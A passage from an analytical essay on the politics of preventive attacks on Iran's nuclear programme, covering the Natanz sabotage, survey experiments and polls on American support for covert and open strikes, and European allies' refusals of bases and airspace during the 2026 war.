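The campaign resumed after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Fakhrizadeh was killed in November. On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut power to the underground enrichment halls and damaged many machines.

Israel formally claimed none of these attacks, but it made little effort to appear uninvolved. Within hours of the April explosion, Israeli news media were reporting that the Mossad was involved. In June Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of the agency, strongly hinted on television that it had sabotaged Natanz. The government may have wanted to be feared without having to defend its conduct at the UN, or its officials may just have wanted credit.

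#### Did sabotage push Iran to 60%?

Two days after the April explosion, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from its previous maximum of 20%. Uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision an answer to the sabotage. The timing and his explanation are good evidence that the attack caused the move.

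Earlier events weaken the case that the explosion led Iran to enrich uranium to 60%. Iran had been breaking the limits in the 2015 agreement since 2019, in response to renewed American sanctions. In February 2021, seven weeks before the explosion, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country might enrich to 60% if it needed to. Iran also had a bargaining motive, since talks on restoring the agreement had opened in Vienna on 6 April and a higher level of enrichment gave it more to trade away.

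Something similar had happened after Fakhrizadeh's death. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a bill that had been before it for months. The law required enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspections. In both cases, someone in Tehran had already prepared the step, and the attack made it easier to take and harder for moderates to oppose.

Sabotage therefore looks more like the trigger for Iran's move to 60% enrichment than the underlying cause. It may still have mattered a great deal, because without the explosion Iran might have held the threat in reserve and bargained it away in Vienna, though nobody can show that it would have.

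The attack also failed to stop Iran's more dangerous enrichment work. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that restoring production in the underground halls could take at least nine months, but within a week of the attack Iran was enriching uranium to 60% at a separate pilot plant on the same site. By 2025 Israel was citing the resulting stockpile to justify an open attack.

Sabotage also cost inspectors access. After an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj in June 2021, Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and refused for months to let the agency replace them. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras. The IAEA, which had no part in the attack, denied this.

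### How the attacker's own citizens react

A democratic government may also hide an operation from its own voters. *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace* (Crandall, Cox and colleagues) argues that public ideas of legitimacy stop democracies from attacking one another openly, so they do it covertly. This assumes that voters would object if they found out. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) tested that assumption in a survey experiment and found respondents more favourable to covert intervention against democracies than the theory implies. Voters should be even more willing to accept sabotage of an unpopular autocracy such as Iran, although the experiment doesn't test that directly.

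Polls had suggested the opposite. In 2012 pollsters asked 1,000 American adults how far the United States should go to stop Iran from producing a nuclear weapon, and more chose military action than covert action. But some respondents may have thought covert action would fail or involve nasty methods, without objecting to secrecy itself.

*Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) reports three survey experiments that kept the circumstances and outcome of an intervention the same and varied whether the government had hidden its role from the American public. Respondents preferred openness, but only weakly, and cared much more about whether the operation succeeded. This held when the operation involved force, when most of the public opposed it beforehand, and when secrecy brought no practical advantage.

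A government may therefore suffer little political damage at home when an operation is exposed, if people think it worked. Officials who say Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years have a political reason to say so, which may bias their estimates.

People also seem more comfortable with cyber attacks than with bombs. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Daphna Canetti tested this in *A fragile public preference for cyber strikes* (2021), with two experiments covering 2,585 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In the first, respondents in all three countries preferred cyber retaliation when given a choice between cyber and conventional responses to an enemy attack. In the second, respondents first watched invented television reports of attacks, and those who saw a lethal cyber attack showed no preference for using cyber weapons.

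Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared more weapons. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to judge possible US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. Each respondent rated ten pairs of strikes. The strikes varied randomly in the weapon used, the chance of success (65% or 95%), and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

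Expected deaths affected support most. When deaths and the chance of success were held equal, respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional weapons and then cluster munitions, with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons last. The preference for cyber over conventional weapons was not strong, and on average respondents neither approved nor disapproved of either.

The scenario also describes an attack by the US military during a war and doesn't mention hiding who did it. The result shows that Americans mind a cyber attack less than a bombing that kills the same number of people, but not that they prefer covert sabotage to an open attack or would accept either before a war had begun.

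### Does a denial calm the target?

Three survey experiments, with full results in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, tested whether a denial works even when people have good reason to disbelieve it. American respondents read that attackers had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and that the evidence pointed to a particular country. They also read that its government had either claimed responsibility or denied involvement. The researchers combined respondents' ratings of four possible responses, from public condemnation to invasion, into a scale from 0 to 100.

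| Accused country | Evidence | Respondents | Effect of denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Observers said that the ships looked Iranian | 954 | −13.7 points |
| Qatar | Observers said that the ships looked Qatari | 477 | −20.4 points |
| Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and news investigations | 492 | −3.0 points |

A bare denial made people noticeably less eager to escalate when the evidence was weak. When the evidence was strong, the effect was so small that it could easily be chance. Doubt about who was responsible seems to explain more of the effect than wounded pride or concern for the country's reputation. In the first experiment, estimates of the share it explains range from about a fifth to nearly half, depending on the method.

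The published questionnaire also swaps the claim and the denial in the scenario reminders for the questions about reputation, insult and certainty. This may be only a labelling error. If respondents saw the swapped reminders, the explanations based on those answers would be unreliable, but the main result should stand because the question about escalation came earlier and had the correct reminder.

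In an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, Americans read about an explosion at a NATO base. Their willingness to bomb or invade Russia did not differ significantly between those told that Russia had claimed responsibility and those told that it had denied it. Together, the results suggest that a denial helps most when people can still find a reason to believe it. A denial was easier to believe for Stuxnet in the summer of 2010 than for the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021.

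People with military training may react differently. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 West Point cadets about a hypothetical attack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Some cadets read about an armed attack and others about a cyber attack, carried out by Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Cadets escalated in 40.7% of the cyber cases and 5.0% of the armed ones. The researchers conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense.

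The first half of that conclusion depends heavily on how escalation was scored. A cadet who always wanted to bomb the insurgents would count as escalating after a cyber attack but not after an armed one, although the preferred response never changed. Sukin and Hedgecock show that the cadets weren't choosing at random, but that doesn't rule out such a fixed preference.

The finding about intensity is more convincing. When Iran's own army had attacked, 27% of cadets wanted to strike Iran physically. When the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, only 7% did, even though most cadets who read about such a group thought those ties were strong. Using a proxy evidently protected the sponsor from physical retaliation. A cyber attack offered less protection, since about a third of the cadets who read about one wanted to respond with physical force.

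All of these experiments put Americans in the position of the target, usually against a weaker country. Iran faced two stronger countries and had reason to hold back whether or not they admitted responsibility. Its leaders also answer to fewer people than American leaders do, and they can influence what the wider public hears.

### Allies who were not told

An ally can be angry about a covert operation even if it has no sympathy for the target. In January 2010 assassins killed Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, a Hamas official, in a Dubai hotel. Dubai's police blamed the Mossad, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement. The killers had travelled on fraudulent passports from several friendly countries, and Britain, Ireland and Australia each expelled an Israeli diplomat that year. They objected mainly to the misuse of their passports, which a government finds harder to overlook than a killing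 abroad because it puts its own citizens at risk.

Stuxnet may have involved an ally more deeply. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped with the operation, and that Dutch political leaders had not been told. If so, the Netherlands took part in what many lawyers consider an illegal use of force without its elected leaders having any say. The story appeared more than fifteen years after the events and had no obvious effect on relations with Washington.

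The April 2021 explosion at Natanz came five days into the Vienna talks, which the Biden administration wanted to succeed. The White House said the United States had not been involved "in any manner". According to the *New York Times*, Israel had given Washington less than two hours' notice, too little to assess the plan or object to it. Britain, France and Germany criticised Iran's move to enrich uranium to 60% but also said they rejected escalatory measures "by any actor", which was about as close as they came to criticising Israel.

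None of these penalties was severe, but neither was the two-month delay in delivering F-16s after Osirak. In the cases on record, covert sabotage therefore drew only slightly less diplomatic punishment than an open raid, and its targets were less sympathetic than Iraq, which was under inspection and abiding by its treaty obligations. Secrecy has a clearer advantage in limiting the target's immediate response. Iran answered sabotage with cyber attacks, bombs aimed at diplomats and more enrichment, but when Israel attacked openly in June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israeli cities within a day. The 2025 attack was also far larger, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference in Iran's response.

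Keeping an ally uninformed lets it deny involvement honestly, as the White House could in 2021. But the target may not believe the denial, and the ally will have had no chance to prepare for retaliation.

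## Do citizens support preventive strikes by their own government?

Voters can judge an overt air strike by their own government the next morning, which they usually cannot do with sabotage. Americans split roughly in half when pollsters ask only about bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Far fewer supported the wider war that began in February 2026. Most of the research covers the United States, and some covers Britain. The results may not hold for Israel, whose citizens live within range of retaliation.

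### Support in survey experiments

The standard experiment is in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013). British and American respondents read about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Its motives were unclear, and it had refused every request to stop. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the American survey, the researchers also varied whether it was a military ally and how much it traded with the United States. Everyone then said whether they would favour a preventive strike on its nuclear sites.

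Roughly half of the Americans surveyed supported striking a non-democracy. Support was 11.4 percentage points lower when the target was a democracy, with a range of about 6 to 17 points allowing for error. Only about a third of the Britons supported striking a non-democracy, but the gap between the two kinds of target was similar.

Tomz and Weeks also examined why the target's type of government affected support for a strike. Respondents found a nuclear-armed democracy less threatening than an autocracy and thought it more immoral to attack one. Expected costs and the chance of failure made little difference. The researchers assigned the type of government at random but not these beliefs, so some people may have called a strike immoral only because they already disliked it. Still, moral objections seem to influence ordinary voters. They are weaker when the target is an autocracy, as Iraq,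 Syria and Iran were when Israel or the United States bombed them.

Respondents may also have read more into the word "democracy" than a system of government. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) repeated the experiment in 2022 with 1,626 American adults and then with another 2,659. They again found less support for striking a democracy, but the effect was strongest among people who scored high on ethnocentrism, a belief that one's own culture is superior. In the first survey, the more ethnocentric half's support for a strike was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the target was a democracy. The other half hardly distinguished between democracies and other countries, though the margins of error for the two halves overlap.

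In the second survey, the advantage of being a democracy shrank by 45% when respondents read that the country's population was mostly non-white. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that many Americans picture a democracy as a white country and are reluctant to strike one partly for that reason. This reluctance would benefit Iran little, because few Americans think of it as a democracy or as culturally close to their own country.

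The scenario presents the strike favourably. Respondents read that it "could prevent the country from making any nuclear weapons", and read nothing about deaths or retaliation. But a week after the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, only 30% of Americans thought the attack had made an Iranian nuclear weapon less likely, and another 30% thought it had made one more likely (Telhami, 2025, *Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less*). If people in the experiment had been equally doubtful, fewer would probably have supported the strike.

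### Is there an American norm against preventive war?

In the early Cold War, American leaders said their country did not wage preventive wars. President Truman called such wars "weapons of dictators", and NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for his administration, predicted that many Americans would find the idea "repugnant". Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes both and contrasts them with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which large majorities in Congress authorised and the public supported.

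In *Preventive War and American Democracy*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone (2007) makes the fullest case that this reluctance to wage preventive war was a real norm that later disappeared. He argues that the norm decisively restrained the United States while Soviet and Chinese power was growing. By the early 1990s, he argues, the Clinton administration could consider attacking North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Bush administration later invaded Iraq without any sign of the old objection.

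The early evidence mostly concerns officials, who had other reasons to avoid a war with the Soviet Union. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers privately compared a strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, which supports Silverstone's argument. It is harder to show that ordinary Americans held the norm against preventive war and then lost it. Supporters of the Iraq war had heard their government call it pre-emption, so some may have objected to preventive war in general but not thought that this was one.

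Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, tested whether nuclear weapons make Americans more willing to attack early. They asked a weighted sample of 1,000 internet users when the United States would be justified in using force against a foreign country. The country's provocations ranged from attempting a strike on the United States to improving its ability to carry one out or only threatening one. One version of the survey described a conventional danger and the other a nuclear one.

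The nuclear version raised support for military force by zero to three points in most cases, which is within the margin of error. When the country was positioning its forces for a strike, support was slightly lower in the nuclear version. Respondents evidently noticed the difference between the versions, because it changed their views on using American nuclear weapons. When a country attempted a nuclear strike, 42.8% thought a nuclear response was justified, compared with 32.0% when it attempted a conventional one.

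This suggests that most Americans do not share the State Department's view that a nuclear danger is too grave for a state to wait until an attack is imminent. If they did, the nuclear version should have made them much readier to use force early. But Anderson and Reiss asked only about countries that already had nuclear programmes capable of threatening the United States. They deliberately left out force meant to prevent or destroy a nuclear capability, so we cannot tell from their results how Americans would judge another strike like the one on Osirak.

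Most Americans support preventive military action in principle. In Chicago Council surveys, 72% said they would use US troops to stop another country from obtaining nuclear weapons (Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*). But only 49% supported airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities when the Council asked as the 2026 war began.

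This comparison understates the gap, because the 72% were asked about using troops, which most people dislike more than bombing. Only 39% supported using troops to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, 33 points fewer than supported using them against an unnamed country. A general question doesn't specify an enemy, president or war, so people can endorse the goal without thinking about what achieving it would involve.

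### The strikes of June 2025

Shortly before Trump ordered US forces to join Israel's attack on Iran, the *Washington Post* found that 45% of American adults opposed US strikes, far more than supported them, according to Middle East Eye's *Far more Americans oppose US strikes on Iran than support them* (2025). Asked in May to choose between a negotiated agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme to peaceful uses and military action to destroy it, 64% preferred the agreement and 24% preferred military action.

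More Americans also supported diplomacy and sanctions than force when they could approve of several measures. Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz, in *More Americans Oppose than Support US Strikes against Iran*, report that in April 2025, 83% favoured diplomacy, 80% tighter sanctions, 59% cyberattacks, 48% airstrikes and 35% sending troops. The 11-point lead of cyberattacks over airstrikes fits the mild preference for cyber weapons that researchers have found in experiments.

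The Chicago Council was polling on 21 June when Trump announced the attack. It asked whether US forces should use the "bunker buster bomb" to weaken Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons, and let people say they didn't know enough to answer. Support rose from 25% before the announcement to 32% after it, while opposition stayed at about 35%. The attack therefore seems to have gained support from some of the undecided but not from its opponents.

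Support looked much higher in other polls. The Tyson Group, a polling firm that had worked for Elon Musk's political committee, surveyed voters on 25 and 26 June and found 50% in favour of more airstrikes like the ones just launched, with 33% against. Support for the bombing rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents once respondents learned that it had targeted only uranium enrichment, according to Axios' *Most voters back Iran strikes, but worry about attacks on U.S* (2025). The pollster, Ryan Tyson, concluded that people support a strike more when they understand the strategic reason for it.

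The voters may instead have been relieved to hear that the attack was limited, since 75% of them feared that the conflict could still grow into a wider war. Some may also have taken the extra information as a hint about the answer the pollster wanted. Tyson didn't test for this by giving a separate group irrelevant information before asking again, so the rise doesn't establish what changed people's answers.

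In July a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found 58% in favour of the strikes and 42% against (JNS, 2025). A later survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute put approval at 60%, according to Iran International's *New poll finds 60% of Americans approved of Trump’s Iran attack* (2025). Telhami thinks the early ceasefire and the absence of American casualties softened the criticism, including from Trump supporters who had warned against getting involved. The answer options also partly explain the higher numbers. The Harris figures add up to 100%, so they include no undecided respondents, although a third of Americans had told the Chicago Council that they didn't know enough.

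### The 2026 war

Political scientists expect a president's popularity to jump when a war starts, an effect known as rallying round the flag. George H. W. Bush's approval rose about 30 points after he won the 1991 Gulf War. In *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a review for the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies, Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) found no such jump after the attack of 28 February 2026. Trump's approval in the *New York Times* average fell from 41% just before the attack to 39% in early April.

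Support for the war itself began at around 40 to 50% in most polls and was usually between 30 and 39% after the first week. Much of the early variation between polls came from how the questions were worded.

| Date | What respondents judged | Support | Oppose | Pollster and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, after the US attack | US forces using a "bunker buster bomb" to weaken Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons | 32% | about 35% | Chicago Council (Smeltz and colleagues) |
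| July 2025 | The bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites | 58% | 42% | Harvard CAPS/Harris (JNS) |
| 27 February to 1 March 2026 | US airstrikes against Iran's nuclear facilities | 49% | 45% | Chicago Council (Smeltz and colleagues) |
| 28 February to 2 March 2026 | "The current U.S. military action" | 50% | 50% | Fox News (Ramsay and Gallagher) |
| 28 February to 1 March 2026 | The "US decision to take military action in Iran" | 41% | 59% | CNN (Smeltz and colleagues) |
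| 1 March 2026 | "Airstrikes against Iran", ordered by "President Trump" | 39% | 52% | *Washington Post* (Smeltz and colleagues) |
| July 2026 | The war with Iran | 30% | 60% | Quinnipiac (Ramsay and Gallagher) |

The *Post* soon polled again without naming Trump and found 42% in support and 40% opposed, as Good Morning America reported. Leaving out his name probably raised support, but opinion may also have changed between the polls, since more Republicans and independents now wanted the strikes to continue.

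Ramsay and Gallagher slightly overstate the case when they write that support never rose in response to what the administration did or said. Only about one in four Americans supported the strikes at the outset, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran*, and Ipsos recorded 38% in mid-March. Many people had probably not yet made up their minds.

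The later decline is clearer. Quinnipiac found 40% support among registered voters in early March and 30% in late July. Gallup found 34% approval in the first half of June. Hogenboom-Jones's *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* compares this figure with Gallup's polls on other American military actions since the 1980s, nearly all of which had majority approval. Most of those polls were taken soon after the fighting started, when approval is usually highest, but even 40% in March would put the Iran war among the least popular at its outset. Approval of the invasion of Iraq was 76% when that war began and 60% nine months later.

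In the Fox poll, 61% of respondents agreed that Iran posed "a real national security threat". But when Quinnipiac asked a week later whether Iran had posed an "imminent military threat" before the attack, 59% said no. Many people evidently distinguished between a real threat and an imminent one, a distinction Trump blurred when he spoke of "imminent threats".

In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026), 65% of US adults called it extremely or very important to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but six in ten believed that US military action had already gone too far. Only 33% thought it extremely or very important to replace Iran's government with a friendlier one.

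Opinion about diplomacy was less settled than the Maryland review suggests. Its abstract reports that majorities thought the United States had not exhausted diplomacy before attacking, but in the CNN poll the review cites, 39% believed the government had not tried hard enough, 27% believed it had, and 33% were unsure.

### Would approval from Congress or the UN help?

Most Americans thought Trump should need congressional approval for the war. In the CNN poll taken as it began, 62% thought he should have to get approval for any further military action. A week later, 59% told Quinnipiac that he should have got approval before attacking. Support was lower, at 51% with 44% opposed, when a poll for the Institute for Middle East Understanding described a war powers resolution that would also require some troops to withdraw.

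Americans' views on whether a strike needs congressional approval depend heavily on party. Before and during the first strikes, 79% of Democrats told the Chicago Council that congressional approval was necessary for using force against Iran's nuclear facilities, compared with 34% of Republicans. Another 47% of Republicans thought it preferable but not necessary. Some Democrats may have wanted approval mainly because they distrusted the president. But Anderson and Reiss found in 2018 that congressional authorisation also affected whether Americans thought force was justified in hypothetical cases that did not name a president.

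Fewer than half of respondents insist on international approval. According to Smeltz and colleagues, 38% thought UN Security Council approval was necessary before attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and 37% thought it was preferable but not necessary. The figures for approval from European and Middle Eastern allies were similar.

People who say international approval is desirable may not change their minds when a government gets it. In a 2011 article, *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and colleagues argued that an endorsement from an international institution reassures voters who doubt their own president's judgement. If they are right, approval would have been especially valuable to Trump, because 59% of Americans had little or no trust in him to make the right decisions about using force in Iran. But he would have had to make his case to other governments first,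 and a refusal might have made those same voters more doubtful.

### Why was support lower in 2026?

Approval in Gallup's June 2026 poll was 24 points lower than in the Harris poll after the 2025 strikes. The pollsters' methods explain some of the gap, but it is too large to dismiss. Commentators have offered several explanations for the war's unpopularity.

Partisanship explains very well who supported the war. Gallup found that 79% of Republicans, 26% of independents and 8% of Democrats approved. Partisanship explains the change in support less well, because Trump was president both times. Support was lower than in the Harris poll by 8 points among Republicans, 26 points among independents and 25 points among Democrats. Trump's overall approval had fallen only from about 44% in the summer of 2025 to 41% on the eve of the war, so that decline cannot explain most of the difference.

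The lack of authorisation also cannot fully explain it, because Trump had not asked Congress to approve the 2025 strikes and had no Security Council mandate for them. Voters may have been more willing to overlook the lack of approval when the bombing lasted one night.

Rising fuel prices probably made the war less popular as it went on, but most people in the CNN poll already disapproved on the first weekend, before drivers had paid more at the pump. Journalists blame fuel prices for much of the opposition because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% called preventing higher oil and gas prices an important goal, slightly more than said the same about preventing an Iranian bomb. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 45% said rising prices would make them less likely to support the campaign, but this is weak evidence because people are poor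 at predicting their own reactions and some of the 45% may have opposed the campaign anyway.

There is less evidence on the effect of casualties. The Chicago Council found about the same support for airstrikes on nuclear sites before and after the attack began (49% and 50%), but few Americans had died by the time polling ended. Trump's approval began falling again in late July, after renewed fighting killed several Americans, but the fighting itself and its economic effects could also have caused the decline.

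Many people also thought the war had no clear purpose. On the first weekend, 60% told CNN that Trump lacked a clear plan for Iran, and a week later 62% told Quinnipiac that his administration had not clearly explained its reasons. These answers may partly reflect a general dislike of Trump. AP-NORC found that 26 or 27% of people trusted him a good deal on each of nuclear weapons, military force abroad and relations with other countries. People who distrust him on all three would probably have said he lacked a plan no matter what he told them.

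The polls suggest that Americans had not turned against bombing nuclear sites in itself. The Chicago Council found 48% in favour of airstrikes on them in April 2025 and 49% as the 2026 war began. In 2025 the government carried out roughly the strikes that question described. In 2026 it killed Iran's supreme leader, called on Iranians to overthrow their government and began a war that was still unresolved six months later. Evidently, many people who could accept the 2025 strikes did not accept the 2026 war.

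We cannot tell from these polls which feature of the larger war lost their support, because the wider aims, longer fighting, deaths and higher prices occurred together. An experiment could separate them by describing different versions of the same war to different respondents, as Tomz and Weeks did with the target's type of government.

### Does public opinion restrain leaders?

In experiments, politicians in democracies take the public's views into account when deciding on military force, according to studies that Rathbun and colleagues cite, including *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz 2019). The decisions on Iran are harder to reconcile with the idea that public opinion strongly restrains leaders. Trump ordered the June 2025 bombing when more Americans opposed it than supported it. He started the second war with wider aims, although at most about half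 the public would support airstrikes confined to nuclear sites.

Public opinion is a weaker restraint on preventive strikes in particular, because they rely on surprise and the public usually learns of the decision only after the attack. A leader can then hope to win voters over with a quick success, as Begin did before the Israeli election of 1981 and Trump partly did in 2025.

Public opinion might still limit how long a war lasts or how far it spreads. Between 60 and 78% of Americans opposed sending ground troops to Iran, depending on the poll. In April 2026, two thirds approved of a two-week ceasefire in return for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump agreed to one, though he also had military and economic reasons to stop. Heavy fighting resumed in July with the war no more popular than before, so if public opinion helped bring about the ceasefire, it was not enough to preserve it.

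Voters can punish the president's party later, though Trump cannot run again. Ramsay and Gallagher think the war is increasing support for Democratic candidates in the November 2026 congressional elections by more than an opposition party normally gains at midterm, but they cannot yet say by how much. The Democrats may find it hard to benefit fully. In a late April ABC/*Washington Post* poll, 34% of Americans said the Democrats would handle Iran better, 32% said the Republicans and 29% said neither.

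## How do allies respond?

Allies can obstruct an attack while it is happening, which voters can rarely do. American bombers and tankers need runways near the fighting and permission to fly over countries on the way. In the earlier bargaining example, a preventive attack stopped being worthwhile once the attacker's loss of allied support was worth more than 10 of the 100 at stake. The 2026 war on Iran gives some idea of such a loss. Several NATO members denied the United States the use of bases or airspace, and President Trump threatened to punish them.

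### What an ally is afraid of

A state that backs its ally in a dispute risks being drawn into a conflict it did not choose, but if it holds back, the ally may not help it in a later dispute. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called these risks entrapment and abandonment in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Reducing one risk usually increases the other, and firm support can also encourage the ally to take more chances. Snyder expected the choice to depend largely on how much the state needs its ally and how far it shares the ally's interest in the dispute.

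Suppose that opening its bases to American bombers raises a country's chance of an Iranian attack by five percentage points, while refusing raises its chance of facing a Russian attack without American help by one point. Opening the bases is then safer only if the Russian attack would do more than five times as much harm. A government in Warsaw could easily believe that it would, but one in Madrid, 3,000 km from the Russian border, might not.

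Iain Henry argues in *What Allies Want* (2020) that allies want the United States to be reliable, by which he means attentive to their own interests, and that its loyalty to another ally can alarm them. American officials have often assumed instead that allies judge the United States by its loyalty, so that giving way over one ally would frighten all the others. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, China threatened small islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, whom Washington supported. Britain and other American allies worried that the United States would be too loyal to Chiang and start a war with China, and they would have preferred it to give up the islands.

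If Henry is right, the United States did not necessarily reassure anyone in Europe by fighting alongside Israel in 2026. Ed Arnold, a European security specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said Europeans were more worried about the United States moving Patriot air-defence systems and ammunition from Germany to the Middle East than about losing some American troops (WSB-TV, *US to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany in next 6-12 months*).

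States also use alliances to hold their partners back. Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008) finds that American attempts to restrain Israel worked in 1973, 1977 and 1991 but failed in 1967 and 1982. They worked only when the United States was willing to use its power, and Israel could sometimes get round them by concealing its plans. In 2026 the United States, which had sometimes restrained Israel, was its partner in the attack. The European allies might have wanted to restrain the United States, but they were weaker and learned of the attack too late.

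Approval from the UN Security Council can make an attack less alarming to allies. Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that governments and citizens treat a Council vote as political reassurance rather than a legal verdict. They take approval as a sign that the major powers have agreed to the operation and that the attacker is less likely to exploit its strength. Alexander Thompson argued in 2006 that approval is informative because the Council's members have conflicting interests, so a government with unlimited aims would struggle to get their consent. Foreign leaders can infer from approval that the attacker's aims are limited, and their voters, who know little about the dispute, can use the Council's decision as a second opinion.

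Germany's conduct in April 2026 fits this argument. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said his country would help secure the Strait of Hormuz if the mission had an international mandate and the German parliament approved it. But German constitutional law restricts military missions abroad, so Merz may have set these conditions to meet legal requirements as much as to get reassurance.

### Bases and airspace in 2026

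The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while Washington was still negotiating with Tehran, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Matthijs (2026) writes in *Europe’s Disjointed Response to the U.S.–Israeli War With Iran* that Washington had consulted its European allies little or not at all, although it expected to use their bases. A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting until July, when Iran attacked tankers and the United States resumed heavy bombing.

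In *Trump lashes out at Europe* (RUSI, 2026), RUSI fellow Kamil Zwolski lists three things Europeans meant when they said that the war had no legal basis: the UN had not approved it, nobody had shown that an Iranian attack was imminent, and the NATO allies had not agreed to the war. The third is a complaint about how Washington treats its allies, and even a lawful attack could provoke it.

Spain went furthest, refusing from the first weekend to let American forces use the Rota naval base and the Morón air base for missions linked to the war. The United States moved 15 aircraft out, including refuelling tankers, according to MercoPress' *Trump threatens to cut off all trade with Spain after base refusal* (2026). By the end of March, Spain had also closed its airspace to American planes involved in the attacks.

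Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that Spain would not help to break international law or repeat "the mistakes of the past", apparently meaning its support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His defence minister, Margarita Robles, said that no single country should act as "guardian of the world". When the White House announced that Spain had changed its mind, she contradicted it the next day, according to KIOS's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026). Spain still accepted some military role, sending its most advanced warship to the Mediterranean to join French and Greek forces.

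Prime Minister Keir Starmer first blocked the use of British bases for strikes on Iran, citing the "mistakes of Iraq" and rejecting "regime change from the skies". Within a day, he allowed the United States to use bases such as Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, for "limited defensive purposes", according to a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times in April. Britain could then say that it was protecting its friends in the region from Iranian retaliation. The distinction between defending allies and joining the attack is hard to maintain in practice, because destroying an Iranian missile launcher both protects the Gulf states and helps the original attack succeed.

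Italy gave a more procedural reason. In late March it denied American bombers permission to land at Sigonella, in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. Defence Minister Guido Crosetto said that American bases in Italy remained active but that Washington needed special permission for uses outside existing agreements, according to Arab News' *Europe pushes back on some US military operations* (2026). He had earlier said the strikes were inconsistent with international law. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, one of Trump's closest friends in Europe, said that "this time, we do not agree".

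France decided case by case. On the last weekend of March it turned down flights for the first time, refusing those that would have carried American weapons to Israel. The French presidency said this was consistent with its policy since the war began. President Emmanuel Macron had warned that military action outside international law endangered global stability, but he condemned Iran's retaliation and sent an aircraft carrier to the region. Israel's defence ministry announced that it would stop buying arms from France, though French arms sales to Israel were already fairly small.

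Germany kept its American bases open without restrictions, including Ramstein, the largest in Europe. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Western governments shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, and that this was "not the moment to lecture our partners and allies". President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, whose office is largely ceremonial, said he believed the war was illegal. Parties on the far left and far right wanted to restrict the bases, but Merz had no plans to do so.

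Poland openly supported the operation, and Matthijs found similar support in the Baltic states, the Czech Republic and Romania. Diplomats told the *Financial Times* that the base refusals had angered Poland and the Baltic governments. One diplomat called the refusals "a complete own goal". For more than a year, European governments had been telling Trump that American bases in Europe helped him project power elsewhere, and they had now shown him that they might not let him use the bases for that.

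These positions fit Snyder's argument fairly well, since the governments most exposed to Russia were the most anxious to please Washington. But exposure to Russia doesn't explain everything. Several diplomats put the refusals down to domestic politics. Spain's main opposition party supported the American campaign and criticised Sánchez harshly, so another government in Madrid might have opened the same bases.

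The refusals made the war less convenient, but there is no sign that they changed its course. When Spain refused, the United States could move its tankers to another country that would accept them. European governments together had considerable leverage, because the campaign relied heavily on their bases and airspace, but each could withhold only its own. An attacker therefore loses little when allies disapprove, as long as enough of them still cooperate.

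### What did Washington do to the allies that refused?

Trump's first reply was to tell reporters on 3 March, "We're going to cut off all trade with Spain." Trade then continued normally, according to *Trump orders halt to US trade with Spain over NATO spending, Iran* (Pamuk and Latona, 2026). Trump repeated the order at a NATO summit in Ankara on 8 July, telling his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to "cut off all trade... including visits", as quoted in *Can U.S. President Donald Trump 'cut off all trade' with Spain?* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

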